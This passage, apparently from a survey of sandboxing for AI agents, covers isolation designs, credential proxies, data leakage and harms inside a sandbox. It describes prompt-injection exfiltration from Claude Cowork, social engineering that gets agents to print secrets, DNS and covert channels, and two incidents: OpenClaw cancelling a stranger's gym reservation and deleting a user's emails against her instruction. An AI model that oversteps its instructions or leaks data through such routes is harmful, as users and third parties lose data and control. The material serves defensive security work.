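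*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) counts every process that runs for an agent as part of that agent, including the model, the code that drives it and any programs they start. Mediation is complete only if none of these processes can act without being checked. *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (2026) lists the routes around the check that a developer would need to close, including direct file access, alternative network programs, changes to code repositories and scripts that run when a package is installed. Its guarantee does not cover any route that bypasses the check.

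A developer can use the kernel to restrict an agent's network access. *Stop Means Stop* (2026), a paper on controls for halting agents, places the agent's tools in a cgroup and attaches rules that let them connect only to the address of a checking program, called the gate. The kernel blocks all other destinations over both IPv4 and IPv6, whether a tool opens a connection or sends a single message. To reach another server, a tool has to ask the gate to contact it.

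### Three designs at Anthropic

Anthropic's account from May 2026 describes three products that handle the request for the credentials file differently.

Code that Claude runs in claude.ai, Anthropic's chat product, runs in a gVisor container on Anthropic's servers, and the container's files last only for the session. A command to print the user's cloud keys finds nothing because the user's files are on another machine. This separation protects the user's laptop very well but prevents Claude from working on the files there. Anthropic's main concern with this design is protecting its own servers and isolating customers from one another.

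Claude Code runs on the developer's machine, and its sandbox uses Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux. The sandbox allows file reads but blocks network access by default, so `cat` can print the credentials but `curl` can't upload them. The printed credentials still reach whoever runs the model, as part of the prompt. Preventing that requires a rule against reading the file, which is more important if the user permits more network access.

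Claude Cowork runs commands in a full virtual machine, using Apple's virtualization software on macOS and Microsoft's on Windows. The machine has its own Linux kernel and contains only two folders from the host, the workspace the user selects and Claude's settings folder. The credentials file is absent unless the user mounts a folder that contains it. Anthropic chose the stronger boundary because it didn't want office workers' safety to depend on approving commands they can't judge.

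A mounted folder still needs careful handling. A symbolic link is a file that points to another location, so a link inside the workspace could point to `~/.aws`. Anthropic warns that the software has to follow the link before it checks the path. Otherwise, a path that appears to be inside the permitted folder can pass the check and lead to a file outside it.

Anthropic moved Cowork's agent loop, the software that sends prompts and processes the model's replies, from the virtual machine to the host so that a failed startup wouldn't disable the whole product. The two commands still run in the virtual machine, so the move changes little for them. But an attacker who exploits a bug in the loop could now gain a process on the user's computer, where previously the same bug would have given them one in the virtual machine.

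Anthropic made a similar change to local MCP servers, the programs that connect the agent to other software on the machine, moving them from the virtual machine to the host. Inside the virtual machine, they were hard to audit, broke when the machine was updated and couldn't reach local databases. They work properly on the host, but the virtual machine no longer limits them. Anthropic treats them like any other software a user installs and lets company administrators decide which ones to allow.

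Cowork's virtual machine also hides the agent's activity from the software that many companies use to monitor employees' computers for signs of an attack. Anthropic lets administrators retrieve event logs afterwards, but acknowledges that this isn't the same as live monitoring.

### Standard components and custom additions

Anthropic reports that the standard components (the hypervisor, seccomp and gVisor) were dependable in all three products, but its own additions had flaws. The network proxy it wrote for Cowork failed because it approved traffic to a permitted destination without checking whose account would receive the data.

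Attackers could exploit three flaws in Claude Code even earlier, before the user had agreed to trust a project. In the most direct case, an attacker could put a settings file containing a command into a shared project. Claude Code read the settings during startup and ran the command before asking whether the user trusted the folder. Anthropic fixed these flaws by making Claude Code wait for the user's answer before reading the project's settings. The flaws are examples of incomplete mediation, because the trust check existed but some actions happened before it.

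Anthropic explains that many skilled attackers have tested the standard components for years, so their developers have already fixed many of the bugs. That is plausible, but the comparison isn't entirely fair. A hypervisor separates two machines in the same way for every customer, while Anthropic's proxy had to decide which uses of Anthropic's own service were legitimate, which no standard component could have done. Developers can't avoid custom code altogether, but they can keep it small and test it harder than the standard components.

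One company's experience also doesn't show that standard components are safe against every agent. *Airlock*, by Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues (2026), cites cases in which agents escaped both containers and virtual machines by exploiting bugs and configuration mistakes. The researchers respond by protecting the component that makes the decisions even when the agent's sandbox fails.

### OpenShell

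Airlock builds on OpenShell, NVIDIA's software for running agents such as OpenClaw under a security policy. Abdollahi and colleagues, writing in November 2026, describe these main parts:

- **The gateway** is the only part that the user deals with. Through it she creates an agent, sets its policy, provides its credentials and sends it tasks.
- **The supervisor** decides whether the agent may contact a given address. It makes the approved connections itself and adds the credentials to them.
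- **The broker** is a small program without special privileges that starts the agent inside the sandbox. It uses Landlock to restrict the agent's files and seccomp to intercept its network calls.
- **The outer fence** blocks every network path out of the sandbox except the channel to the supervisor. Another component, the compute driver, installs it.

If the agent runs `cat ~/.aws/credentials`, the kernel blocks the read under the Landlock rules unless the policy lists the file. If it runs `curl`, the broker intercepts the connection attempt and forwards it to the supervisor, which checks the policy and doesn't find the attacker's address there. An agent that disabled the broker would still be inside the outer fence and could contact no program except the supervisor.

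This arrangement is fairly recent. The May 2026 version of NVIDIA's *How OpenShell Works* described a supervisor inside every sandbox that started the agent as a restricted process. Abdollahi and colleagues describe the sandbox and supervisor as running separately, for example in two containers. The May version of OpenShell could update network rules and credentials while an agent was running, but changing the file and process restrictions meant creating a new sandbox.

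### What Airlock adds

Containers on the same machine share a kernel, so an agent that takes control of the kernel can also take over a supervisor in another container. Airlock puts the agent and the supervisor in separate confidential virtual machines. The processor and its firmware, the low-level software that controls the hardware, protect the memory of a confidential virtual machine even from the host's operating system and hypervisor. Abdollahi and colleagues assume that the agent may completely control its own virtual machine's kernel and that the host may be helping it.

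The agent's machine has no usable disk or network card of its own. Instead, it has one device for files and another for connections, both served by the supervisor's machine. A request to open the credentials file goes to a monitor on the supervisor's machine, which checks file requests from every process in the agent's machine. The monitor applies the user's policy to the agent's sandbox and Airlock's built-in rules to processes with administrator rights. For connections, the agent holds only fake credentials. The supervisor replaces them with the real ones when it sends a request to an approved service, so a thief who copies everything in the agent's machine gets no working credentials.

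Airlock also logs file activity and network connections and copies the log to Azure Confidential Ledger, a Microsoft service that accepts new entries but never changes old ones. A new encrypted web connection has to wait until the ledger has stored its record. An attacker who later takes over the supervisor's machine can stop producing honest records but can't rewrite those already in the ledger.

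No commercial processor with the necessary Arm features was available when the team wrote the paper, so they used an emulator to test whether the system worked and measured its speed on a development board that imitates the missing features in software. They then ran 12 agent tasks six times each on Airlock and on unmodified OpenShell in a single confidential virtual machine.

| Average per task | OpenShell | Airlock | Airlock with the ledger |
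|---|---|---|---|
| Total time | 85.7 seconds | 91.4 seconds | 95.0 seconds |
| Time for local work, excluding the model and remote tools | 15.5 seconds | 20.7 seconds | not given |

Total time rose by only 7% without the ledger, even though local work took 33% longer, because the agent spent most of its time waiting for the model. Separate tests found that the connection between the two machines carried 51–70% less data per second than an ordinary connection inside one machine. Most file operations were at most 14% slower, but throughput fell by 35% when a program saved each small change to disk before continuing. The researchers didn't check whether the agents completed the tasks correctly.

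These measurements are of speed. The case for Airlock's security rests on an analysis of its design, which assumes that the processor, the firmware and everything in the supervisor's machine work correctly. The analysis doesn't cover an agent that misuses a service it has permission to contact. An agent and a malicious host could still pass information to each other through the timing of certain operations.

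Anthropic's experience with custom components is also a reason for caution about Airlock, which adds about 12,600 lines of code to existing software. Roughly three-quarters of those lines run in the firmware or the supervisor's machine, where a bug could undermine the protection. The agent can choose what requests it sends to much of this code, including the programs that handle its files and connections.

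## How far does a sandbox keep private data private?

An agent can leak data only if it can read the data and there is a path from the agent to someone who isn't entitled to see it. A sandbox protects privacy by removing the agent's access, the path, or both. Most useful agents have to read some private data and send their output somewhere, so a sandbox usually has to limit which data can reach whom.

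### Whose data?

A user's files often contain other people's private data as well as the user's own. A company's customer table, for example, contains records of thousands of people who never chose to run an agent and will probably never learn that one read their data.

On shared servers, an agent might also reach other customers' data. *AgentBay* (Piao, Min and colleagues, 2025) describes Alibaba Cloud's service of the same name, which gives each session its own virtual machine and private file system and blocks traffic between sessions by default. This isolates the cloud provider's customers from one another, but it doesn't protect the people listed in a customer table that a user has put in her own sandbox.

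Finally, the agent's operator has secrets too, such as the keys the agent uses to log in to other services. *Caging the Agents* (2026), a security design for healthcare agents, reports an audit that found such keys in startup scripts, workspace files and settings files that any account on the machine could read.

An agent can also expose one colleague's data to another. NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* describes agents that held individual users' credentials but answered anyone authorised to use the internal network. Someone could use such an agent to read a colleague's documents even if its sandbox worked perfectly. NVIDIA recommends restricting who can talk to the agent and matching its permissions to those of the person asking.

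### One workspace, four configurations

Suppose a developer asks an agent to fix a bug in a program that charges customers through a payment service. Her workspace holds the source code, a customer table and a key for the payment service. The agent needs to read the code and call the service to test its fix, but it doesn't need the table. The documentation of a package she installed contains hidden instructions to send everything in the workspace to an attacker.

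With file limits only, the agent can read the code and the key but not the table, and it can connect to any address. With network limits only, it can read all three but can connect only to the model provider and the payment service. In the last configuration, both limits apply and a program outside the sandbox holds the key.

| Configuration | Source code | Customer table | Service key |
|---|---|---|---|
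| No limits | Can go anywhere | Can go anywhere | Can go anywhere |
| File limits only | Can go anywhere | Agent can't read it | Can go anywhere |
| Network limits only | Can go to the provider and the payment service | Can go to the provider and the payment service | Can go to the provider and the payment service |
| Both, with the key outside | Can go to the provider and the payment service | Agent can't read it | Agent can use it but can't read it |

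File limits alone are weaker than the table suggests. A thief who has the service key may be able to request the customer records from the payment service, so hiding the local copy gives little protection.

Network limits alone don't stop the agent from leaking secrets in its own output. The agent could write the key into its bug fix, and the developer might publish the fix. NVIDIA's testers exploited a similar path against agents whose network limits worked. They posed as users with a technical problem, led the agent through a series of errors and persuaded it that the secrets in its environment were the cause. The agent then printed the secrets in the chat. Network limits don't cover the agent's replies to its user, so the secrets must be kept where the agent can't read them.

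NVIDIA's earlier sandboxing guidance requires network limits but only recommends blocking reads outside the workspace. This priority makes sense if the list of permitted network destinations is short. As the list grows, the developer depends more on limiting which files the agent can read.

### The lethal trifecta

An agent usually has no reason to send private data to a stranger unless somebody gives it one. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, describes the combination that lets an attacker do this:

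- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any text or image that an attacker could control
- the ability to communicate externally

The attacker uses prompt injection to make the agent send out the data. Willison says the attack works because models can't reliably distinguish the user's instructions from those in a web page.

Removing any one element breaks this attack. If the workspace contains nothing private, the agent may obey the attacker but has nothing worth sending. If the agent never reads untrusted content, the attacker can't instruct it. If the agent can't communicate externally, it may collect the data but can't send it to the attacker.

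Removing private data or external communication is better than removing untrusted content. A leak requires both private data and external communication, so removing either one also prevents leaks that involve no attacker. Removing untrusted content doesn't help if the model misbehaves by itself. It is also hard, because a coding agent constantly reads other people's code, and in Anthropic's phishing test the malicious text came from the user.

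Users can also assemble the trifecta without noticing. Willison's example is a GitHub connector that could read private code, read public issues, which anyone can write, and publish proposed changes. That single tool supplied all three elements. An email tool comes close to supplying all three, since an attacker can email the agent.

The ways an agent can send data out are similarly easy to overlook. If an agent's reply includes an image, the chat program may fetch it from an address that the agent chose, which can contain stolen text. The fetch happens on the user's device, outside any sandbox around the agent's shell commands.

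One way to separate the elements is to have an agent with no access to private data read the web pages and pass a few facts to a second agent that has the private data. Anthropic sees some promise in this but warns that the second agent may trust a report from another agent more than the original page. An attacker who gets instructions into the report then benefits from that trust. A report limited to fixed fields, such as a date and a price, leaves much less room for instructions than a paragraph does.

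### Using a key without seeing it

Developers often pass keys to programs through environment variables, which are settings a program receives when it starts. This is reasonable when the developer wrote all the code in the container. But an agent that can run commands can print every variable with `printenv`, and the harness then adds the output, including any keys, to the prompt.

Private data can also leak by accident. Chen and Zhang (2026), in *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, examined 17,022 skills, which are add-ons that package instructions and code for an agent. Debug logging accounted for 73.5% of the vulnerabilities they found. When a programmer prints a key while testing an ordinary program, anyone who can see the screen or the log can read it, but the same line of code in a skill puts the key in the model's context.

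Airlock's supervisor is an example of a credential proxy, which lets the agent use a key it never receives. Deno Sandbox, a hosted service that Willison (2026) describes, works like this:

1. The developer gives the service her key and lists the hosts that may receive it.
2. Inside the sandbox, the environment variable contains a meaningless placeholder.
3. The agent's code puts the placeholder in a request, exactly where the key would go.
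4. The request passes through a proxy outside the sandbox. If the destination is on the list, the proxy replaces the placeholder with the key.
5. The destination receives a normal authenticated request and replies.

Docker's *Manage credentials* describes a similar arrangement in which a proxy on the host overwrites the part of the request that identifies the sender.

The proxy has to decrypt an encrypted request to change it, so it can read everything the agent sends through it and becomes part of the trusted computing base. It also needs to check the replies, because some services repeat parts of a request in their response, which could reveal the key to the agent.

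In *Caging the Agents*, the proxy hides the key, but an attacker who takes over an agent can still make any request that the proxy accepts. This is still much better than losing the key, because the attacker can't use the account from another machine or after the operator shuts down the agent, and the proxy can cap the number and size of requests.

*API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion after testing one commercial product, Corvic Security Vault. The agent completed an authenticated request without holding a reusable key, and unrelated sites received no key. The test used read-only requests from the researchers' own account, so it shows that separating the agent from the key works in one configuration but doesn't establish that the separation withstands a determined attacker. The paper lists deciding which actions to authorise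 as one of the remaining problems.

For websites that accept only a typed password, AgentBay lets a person take control of the sandbox's screen, log in and hand control back. The agent never holds the password, but afterwards it works in a browser logged in to the account.

### A leak through an approved address

Claude Cowork's original network limits failed in a way that would be easy to repeat. Its allowlist included the address of Anthropic's own service, which Cowork has to contact, but that service also lets customers upload files to their accounts.

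The attack began with a malicious file in the user's workspace that contained hidden instructions and a key to the attacker's own Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions, read other files in the workspace and uploaded them using the attacker's key. The network proxy allowed the upload because it went to an approved address, so the attacker got the files even though the virtual machine worked as designed.

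The Decoder's *Claude Cowork hit with file-stealing prompt injection days after Anthropic's launch* reports that the security firm PromptArmor documented the attack two days after Cowork's preview release. According to PromptArmor, another researcher had already reported the underlying flaw in Anthropic's chat product.

Anthropic, which had thought of the allowlist as a set of safe destinations, now recommends thinking of each entry as a "capability grant", because the agent can use every function available at that address. In this case, permission to contact Anthropic also allowed the agent to upload files to any Anthropic customer's account.

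Anthropic fixed the problem with a second proxy, which inspects traffic to Anthropic's service and accepts only requests that carry the token issued to that virtual machine, so it rejects requests with the attacker's key. The proxy also blocks request headers that could make Anthropic's servers fetch material from elsewhere.

This proxy runs inside the virtual machine because Anthropic's servers can't distinguish a Cowork request from any other customer's request. However, an agent that took full control of the virtual machine could presumably interfere with the proxy.

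OpenAI had a related problem in ChatGPT. Willison describes how the security firm Parameter Labs got code out of a sandboxed preview and into the surrounding page. The page accepted scripts from only a few domains, but one was YouTube, and an attacker could make a YouTube function return any script they chose. Anyone who opened the attacker's shared link while logged in could have had private data stolen. OpenAI has since fixed the flaw.

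A narrower rule reduces this kind of risk. *Credential proxy*, from the documentation for the secrets manager fnox, gives the example of a GitHub token that works only for certain types of request to one organisation's repositories. But if one of those repositories is public, the agent could still paste the customer table into a comment there, using the right token at an approved address. To prevent this, the developer would have to exclude public repositories or forbid the agent to post.

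Leaks like these are also hard to notice afterwards. Anthropic points out that when an agent follows a malicious instruction to send out data, the log shows only a successful, authorised request.

### What the model provider receives

All four configurations in the worked example let data reach the model provider, because the prompts sent to a cloud model contain whatever the agent has read. Limits on file access reduce what goes into those prompts, but they don't hide a file from the provider if the agent is allowed to open it.

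*PLANTWIN* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes execution isolation, which controls what an agent can do, from its own system, PlanTwin, which controls what the cloud model can observe. The user could run a model locally instead, but a small local model plans less well. Confidential computing can protect data while the provider's hardware processes it, but it doesn't reduce how much data the model receives.

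PlanTwin gives the cloud model a simplified description of the workspace. In one of the paper's examples, a developer wants to check an authentication module for security problems and compare it with a payment module. The folder also contains live keys and a version history with developers' names. Software on her machine prepares the description in four stages:

1. It classifies each item, for example as a code file or a container of secrets, and notes what the item can be used for.
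2. It removes names, addresses, file paths, keys and other identifying details.
3. It replaces exact values with broad categories, such as "small", "medium" or "large" for a file's size.
4. It puts the result into a fixed format that has no field for free text.

The cloud model's input shows two code files labelled as an authentication module and a payment module, a container of secrets, and some links between them. The model outputs a plan to audit both modules, compare the findings and summarise the differences. A local program called the gatekeeper checks each step, runs it on the real files and simplifies the results before returning them.

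Local software therefore has to do any work that involves reading the code. This works well when the cloud model only has to choose and order the steps, but much less well when the user wants it to write the bug fix, since it would have to see the code.

Yu and colleagues tested PlanTwin on 60 synthetic tasks with four cloud models. They scored each plan by comparing its operations with the expected ones, with a score of 1 meaning a perfect match.

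| Cloud model | Score with the raw files | Score with PlanTwin | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.843 | 0.808 | 4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.832 | 0.689 | 17% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 0.802 | 0.792 | 1% |
| GLM 5 | 0.834 | 0.810 | 3% |

The paper's abstract reports a loss of less than 2.2%, but that figure compares the full system with versions of PlanTwin that skip some stages. The comparison with raw files is more relevant to a user deciding whether to adopt PlanTwin. The best local model scored only 0.567, so PlanTwin preserved much of the benefit of a cloud model. The scores don't measure whether the agents would have completed the tasks.

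None of the sensitive items in the test files reached the cloud models. The fixed format nearly guarantees this, and the result held when the researchers switched off the removal stage. Ordinary redaction, which searches the text for patterns that look like secrets, gave a higher planning score of 0.887 with Kimi but let through 16.5% of the sensitive items. In coding tasks it missed 88%, largely because the secrets were embedded in code.

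A description can identify a file without quoting it. Yu and colleagues simulated an attacker who sees a file's description and tries to pick that file out of 15 candidates. Random guessing succeeded 6.6% of the time. Knowing the file's type raised this to 33.5%, adding its role raised it to 78.6%, and using all the disclosed fields raised it to 94.1%.

PlanTwin's answer is a disclosure budget for each file. Revealing the file's type costs 0.5 points, its role costs 2 and each link to another file costs 3. Once a file reaches its limit, the gatekeeper refuses to reveal more about it. The aim is to keep the file indistinguishable from at least k − 1 others. If an attacker's background knowledge favours any one of these files over another by a factor of at most η, and the files are otherwise equally likely, the chance of a correct guess is at most

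η / (η + k − 1).

With ten matching files and no background knowledge (k = 10, η = 1), the limit is 10%. If background knowledge can favour one file by a factor of five, the limit rises to 36%. The formula is only useful if k is large enough, and the guessing experiment shows how quickly a few details can shrink k. The experiment also shows why PlanTwin needs a budget, but it ran without one, so it didn't test how well the budget works.

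The budget also runs out. When the researchers ran 58 tasks in sequence without resetting it, the average planning score fell only from 0.773 to 0.767, but the coding score fell from 0.753 to 0.520 because the coding tasks repeatedly used the same files.

### Lampson's confinement problem

Computer scientists studied leaks from sandboxed programs long before AI agents existed. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) imagines a customer who runs someone else's program, which needs some of the customer's data to do its job. The confinement problem is how to prevent the program from passing that data to the program's owner. When an attacker influences an AI agent, the user is in the customer's position and the attacker is in the owner's.

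Lampson sorts the possible leaks into three kinds. One kind, the storage channel, is anything that the program can change and an outsider can read, such as a file. The program can leak data through a file without changing its contents. If the system locks a file while a program has it open, another program can learn one bit each time it tests whether the file is locked.

Legitimate channels are outputs the program is supposed to produce. Lampson's example is a bill for the program's services, whose amount could encode part of the customer's data. An agent's bug fix and its requests to approved addresses are also legitimate channels.

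A covert channel carries information through something that was never intended to carry it. For example, a program could compute heavily to signal a 1 and pause to signal a 0, while another program on the same machine measures how fast the system runs. Later writers often use the term for storage channels as well.

Even a very slow covert channel can leak a key. At one bit per second, leaking a 256-bit key takes a little over four minutes. A 10-megabyte customer table contains 80 million bits and would take about two and a half years. Covert channels therefore threaten keys much more than large collections of data, which is another reason to keep keys out of the sandbox.

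Lampson's strictest rule, total isolation, forbids a confined program from calling any other program. He considers this impractical because even ordinary requests to the operating system can leak information. Alternatively, the user can determine what goes into each channel. For example, she could accept only "pass" or "fail" from an agent that checks her code. Each answer would carry at most one bit, so leaking a 256-bit key would take at least 256 answers.

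Another option is to accept a small leak and limit its speed. If a token expires after an hour, a channel slower than one bit every 14 seconds can't deliver all 256 bits in time. NVIDIA recommends short-lived tokens for the more general purpose of limiting what an attacker can do with a stolen one.

An attacker who uses system load as a channel needs a program on the same machine to receive the signal, which is more plausible on a server shared by many customers than on a developer's laptop. Attackers will usually try faster channels first, such as name lookups. Before a program connects to a website, it gets the site's numeric address from a name server. An agent can put a stolen key into the name it looks up, and if the attacker runs the name server for that domain, the lookup delivers the key. A single lookup can carry a 256-bit key. NVIDIA therefore advises limiting lookups to trusted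 name servers, though this helps only if those servers refuse suspicious names instead of passing them on.

### Data left behind

Lampson's rules assume that the confined program has no memory from one run to the next. Otherwise, the program could collect data while serving one customer and release it to another caller. Reusing a sandbox for several tasks violates this assumption.

NVIDIA warns that long-running sandboxes accumulate downloaded code, cached credentials and files from earlier projects. Its testers found access tokens in command histories, code repositories and settings files. An attacker who takes over one task might therefore get secrets left over from earlier ones. AgentBay avoids this by destroying the virtual machine at the end of each session. Where that would be too inconvenient, NVIDIA suggests rebuilding the sandbox on a schedule, such as once a week.

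Reuse can also bring the lethal trifecta together over several sessions. An agent might read a malicious web page on Monday, save the instructions in its notes and open the customer table on Tuesday. Neither session combines private data with new untrusted content, but the notes carry Monday's instructions into the session with the customer data. Anthropic expects this problem to grow as agents keep more memory between sessions. Any store that agents share poses the same risk. In one of the 2026 incidents, agents in separate sandboxes left each other instructions in a shared package cache.

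Stored text can become dangerous even when people handle it for good reasons. After the phishing test, Anthropic's staff posted the working malicious prompt in Slack to discuss it. Someone then noticed that some of the company's agents read Slack, so the staff added a distinctive marker to the thread to let them know if an agent read it.

Destroying a sandbox doesn't delete copies of private data outside it. The model provider may have kept the prompts, and the operator may have kept logs of commands and their output. These logs are useful for investigating a leak, but they may contain the same customer records and keys that the sandbox was supposed to protect. An operator can reduce the risk by removing secrets before writing the log, restricting who can read it and deleting old entries. Airlock uses an append-only ledger, so entries can't be deleted and private data has to be kept out from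 the start.

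## Which harms can an agent cause without leaving its sandbox?

A sandbox limits which files, services and accounts an agent can reach. It does much less to control how the agent uses those it needs for its job. An agent with access to a mailbox can delete the mail, and one with access to a payment account can spend the money, without breaking any rule the sandbox enforces. It can also ruin the files it is editing, produce work that causes harm when used, or leave behind instructions that affect later sessions.

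### The gym booking

In August 2026, the Australian broadcaster ABC reported that a man named Andrew had asked OpenClaw, running on one of Anthropic's models, to book gym classes for him. Schneier on Security's *AI Genie in the Wild* (2026) quotes the report. Within minutes, the agent found a way to book classes several weeks further ahead than the gym intended. Andrew was fourth on the waiting list for another class and asked whether the agent could move him to the top. The agent found that the booking system let any user cancel anyone else's reservation. It tested this on the person who was first on the list, and the cancellation went through.

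According to Engadget's *An OpenClaw agent reportedly hacked a gym's booking system*, Andrew moved up to third after the agent cancelled another person's place. He asked the agent to undo the cancellation, but it could not put the other person back.

These accounts all depend on ABC's report, and neither Anthropic nor the developer of the booking software responded to requests for comment. The accounts differ on how far the agent acted on its own. The Coalition for Secure AI, or CoSAI (2026), calls the cancellation unprompted, although Andrew had asked to move up the list. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) describes it more carefully as a way of carrying out his request that he hadn't intended or explicitly approved.

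CoSAI uses the case to distinguish whether an agent can reach a resource from what it may do there. Andrew's agent needed to reach the booking service. CoSAI argues that no isolation boundary would have stopped the cancellation, because the agent's access specified which functions of the service it could call but not whose reservations it could change.

CoSAI's remedy is to tie every action to a principal (the person or agent responsible for it), an action, a resource and a condition. For the gym, that might look like this:

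| Element | What the agent could do | A narrower rule |
|---|---|---|
| Principal | Act for Andrew | Act for Andrew, under its own identity |
| Action | Book and cancel | Book and cancel |
| Resource | Anyone's reservation | Andrew's reservations |
| Condition | Any date the software accepts | Dates within the gym's booking period |

Finding something to enforce the narrower rule is difficult. The gym's server is the obvious choice because it stores who owns each reservation, but it didn't check ownership. If Andrew had given his agent a credential that covered only his own reservations, the server would presumably have ignored that limit too. CoSAI wants such cases to fail closed, meaning an agent gets no access if the service can't enforce the restriction. Under that policy, Andrew's agent couldn't have booked anything.

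Andrew could instead have put a proxy between the agent and the gym's booking service to check each cancellation against a list of his own reservations. The proxy would have to parse the service's requests, and someone would have to write a similar one for every other service the agent uses. But it would have stopped the cancellation, so CoSAI's claim about isolation boundaries is too strong if a sandbox includes a proxy like this. The claim holds for the more common network limits, which check only a request's destination.

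### The deleted emails

In February 2026, Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, asked the agent OpenClaw to suggest which emails in her inbox to archive or delete, and to do nothing until she told it to. It began clearing out the inbox without her approval. She couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the Mac mini hosting it and killed its processes, according to her posts quoted in Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails*.

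Yue says the inbox was too big for the model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once. OpenClaw therefore compacted the conversation, replacing earlier parts with a summary that left out her instruction. The same request had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* notes that her rule existed only in the chat, where compaction was likely to remove it eventually. The agent later told Yue that it remembered the rule and had broken it. That is weak evidence against her explanation, because she had just restated the rule in her question.

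The damage may have been smaller than the headlines suggest. The agent wrote to Yue that it had trashed and archived hundreds of emails, and people can usually recover mail from an archive or a trash folder. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* records only that the agent reportedly tried to delete her emails.

Running OpenClaw in a virtual machine wouldn't have protected the inbox. The agent needed a connection to the mail service to read the messages, and it could use the same connection to move them to the trash.

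### Narrower permissions

Yue had asked only for suggestions, so the agent needed only a read-only credential for her mail. The mail service would then have refused every deletion, whether or not the model retained her instruction. Read-only access doesn't keep the mail private, though, and the agent couldn't have used it to archive anything even after she approved its suggestions.

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written by the Australian Signals Directorate and five agencies from allied countries, recommends just-in-time credentials for steps like this. The agent normally cannot make high-impact changes and receives the power to do so only when a particular change comes up. For example, once Yue had approved a list of emails, the agent could have received a credential that let it archive those emails and then expired.

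Expiry limits how long an agent or a thief can use a credential, but not how much damage they can do in that time. Yue's agent deleted hundreds of emails before she reached her computer, and a one-hour token probably wouldn't have expired soon enough to stop it. A cap on the number of actions would have been more useful. If a proxy had allowed only 20 deletions an hour, she would have lost at most 20 emails in the first hour.

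An agent can also cause harm by using its permissions for someone who lacks them. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give an invented example of an agent that installs security patches and can write anywhere in the file system. An employee outside the IT group asks it to install a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs, which the employee couldn't have done herself. Security engineers call a program a confused deputy when someone with fewer privileges gets it to act for them. To prevent this, the system has to check both the employee's permissions and the agent's for each request. If it checks only when the agent starts, the agent can keep relying on an approval that no longer applies.

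### Permissions that shrink when agents delegate

Some agents start sub-agents to do part of a job. CoSAI points out that a sub-agent can be perfectly sandboxed and still inherit all of its parent's authority. It wants every sub-agent to have its own identity and permissions no wider than its parent's. Suppose an agent organising a conference on a $5,000 budget starts a sub-agent to book a room. The sub-agent may need to pay one venue up to $2,000, but it doesn't need the guest list or the rest of the budget.

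Keeping each sub-agent within its parent's limit isn't enough when the limit is an amount of money. If the conference agent starts four sub-agents and lets each spend $5,000, none exceeds its parent's limit, but together they can spend $20,000. Either the parent has to divide its budget among them, or the payment service has to count all their spending against one total.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also want every delegation to have an expiry time and a record of who granted it. The record helps an investigator work out which agent made a payment and where its permission came from, but it doesn't stop the sub-agent from booking the wrong room for $1,900.

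### Approval for irreversible actions

Like Del Rosario and colleagues, the agencies recommend human approval for actions that are hard to undo, such as resetting systems or deleting critical records. They add that the system's designers or operators should decide which actions need approval. An agent that makes this decision can exempt itself by mistake.

People can get the classification wrong too. Cancelling a reservation looks reversible because someone who cancels can often book again. Andrew's agent cancelled the other person's place and only then found that it couldn't restore it. A cautious designer would treat an action as irreversible until somebody has tested a way to undo it, though this would mean more interruptions.

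Approval also protects the person who gives it more than it protects anyone else. Yue would surely have refused to let the agent delete hundreds of her emails without seeing them first. Andrew might have refused to approve cancelling a stranger's reservation, but the stranger had to rely on his conscience.

The Australian Signals Directorate advises individuals to use agents only for low-risk tasks that don't involve sensitive information. Booking a gym class seems like such a task, so that advice alone wouldn't have prevented this incident. The directorate also recommends that a person review what an agent does, particularly when it deals with outside services or other users, and this advice fits the incident better.

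### Damage inside the workspace

An agent must be able to change files to fix a program or edit a report, so it can also damage them. Anthropic acknowledges that a compromised Claude could still damage anything in the folder that a Cowork user shares with it. Damage can also happen without an attacker. Wu and colleagues' destructive Makefile deletes only files in the project folder, so a sandbox that limits writing to that folder would allow the deletion.

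Users can reduce this risk by separating the files an agent reads from the files it writes. For example, an agent making an annual summary of twelve monthly spreadsheets needs to read twelve files and write one. If the spreadsheets are read-only, the agent can't damage them, even if its summary is useless.

That arrangement doesn't work when the job is to correct the originals. A folder setting that forbids deletion helps a little, but an agent that can edit a document can still replace its contents with nonsense. It is better to have the agent work on copies and compare them with the originals before replacing anything. Snapshots also let the user restore an earlier version, as long as the agent can't delete them and someone notices the damage in time. A wrong figure in a spreadsheet, unlike an empty folder, might go unnoticed until the next audit.

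### Output that other people and programs use

An agent's work usually leaves the sandbox when the agent finishes. For example, a developer runs the agent's bug fix on her laptop, or an accounting program pays the invoices that the agent marked as correct. Even if the agent can't make payments itself, it can cause one by marking a false invoice as correct.

Coding tools have a version of this problem. In July 2026, Pillar Security published research with seven case studies in which interactions between a restricted agent and trusted software outside its sandbox defeated the intended boundary. Summarising the research in SC Media, Pillar's Ziv Karliner concludes that the security boundary has to include every system that can receive, trust or act on the agent's output. Pillar sells security for AI systems, so it has an interest in defining the boundary broadly, but the accounting example leads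 to the same conclusion.

Karliner therefore recommends testing what happens to an agent's output after it leaves the sandbox, including which tools act on it and which processes run it. A coding agent's output might go to the developer's editor, the server that builds the program and the colleague who installs it. A company can't put all of these inside the sandbox, because the code is written for them to use, but it can limit what each does automatically with a file that came from an agent.

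The company can also require a review before anyone uses the output. It has to hold the output until the reviewer releases it, because a program that acts on new files immediately may do the damage before the reviewer opens them. Software can do simple checks automatically, such as verifying that an invoice comes from a known supplier and that the bank details match the ones on record. A developer can also run new code in a second sandbox that has no passwords or network connection.

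Reviewers will still miss problems, particularly in long changes that look routine. Tests in a second sandbox also won't reveal code that misbehaves only when it has a network connection.

Agents often read other agents' output. In a hypothetical scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, an agent makes up an output, and the agents further along accept it as true. Their guidance suggests having redundant agents check each other's work. This should catch random mistakes, but if all the agents use the same model, they may share a misconception and agree on a wrong answer.

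### Instructions that survive the session

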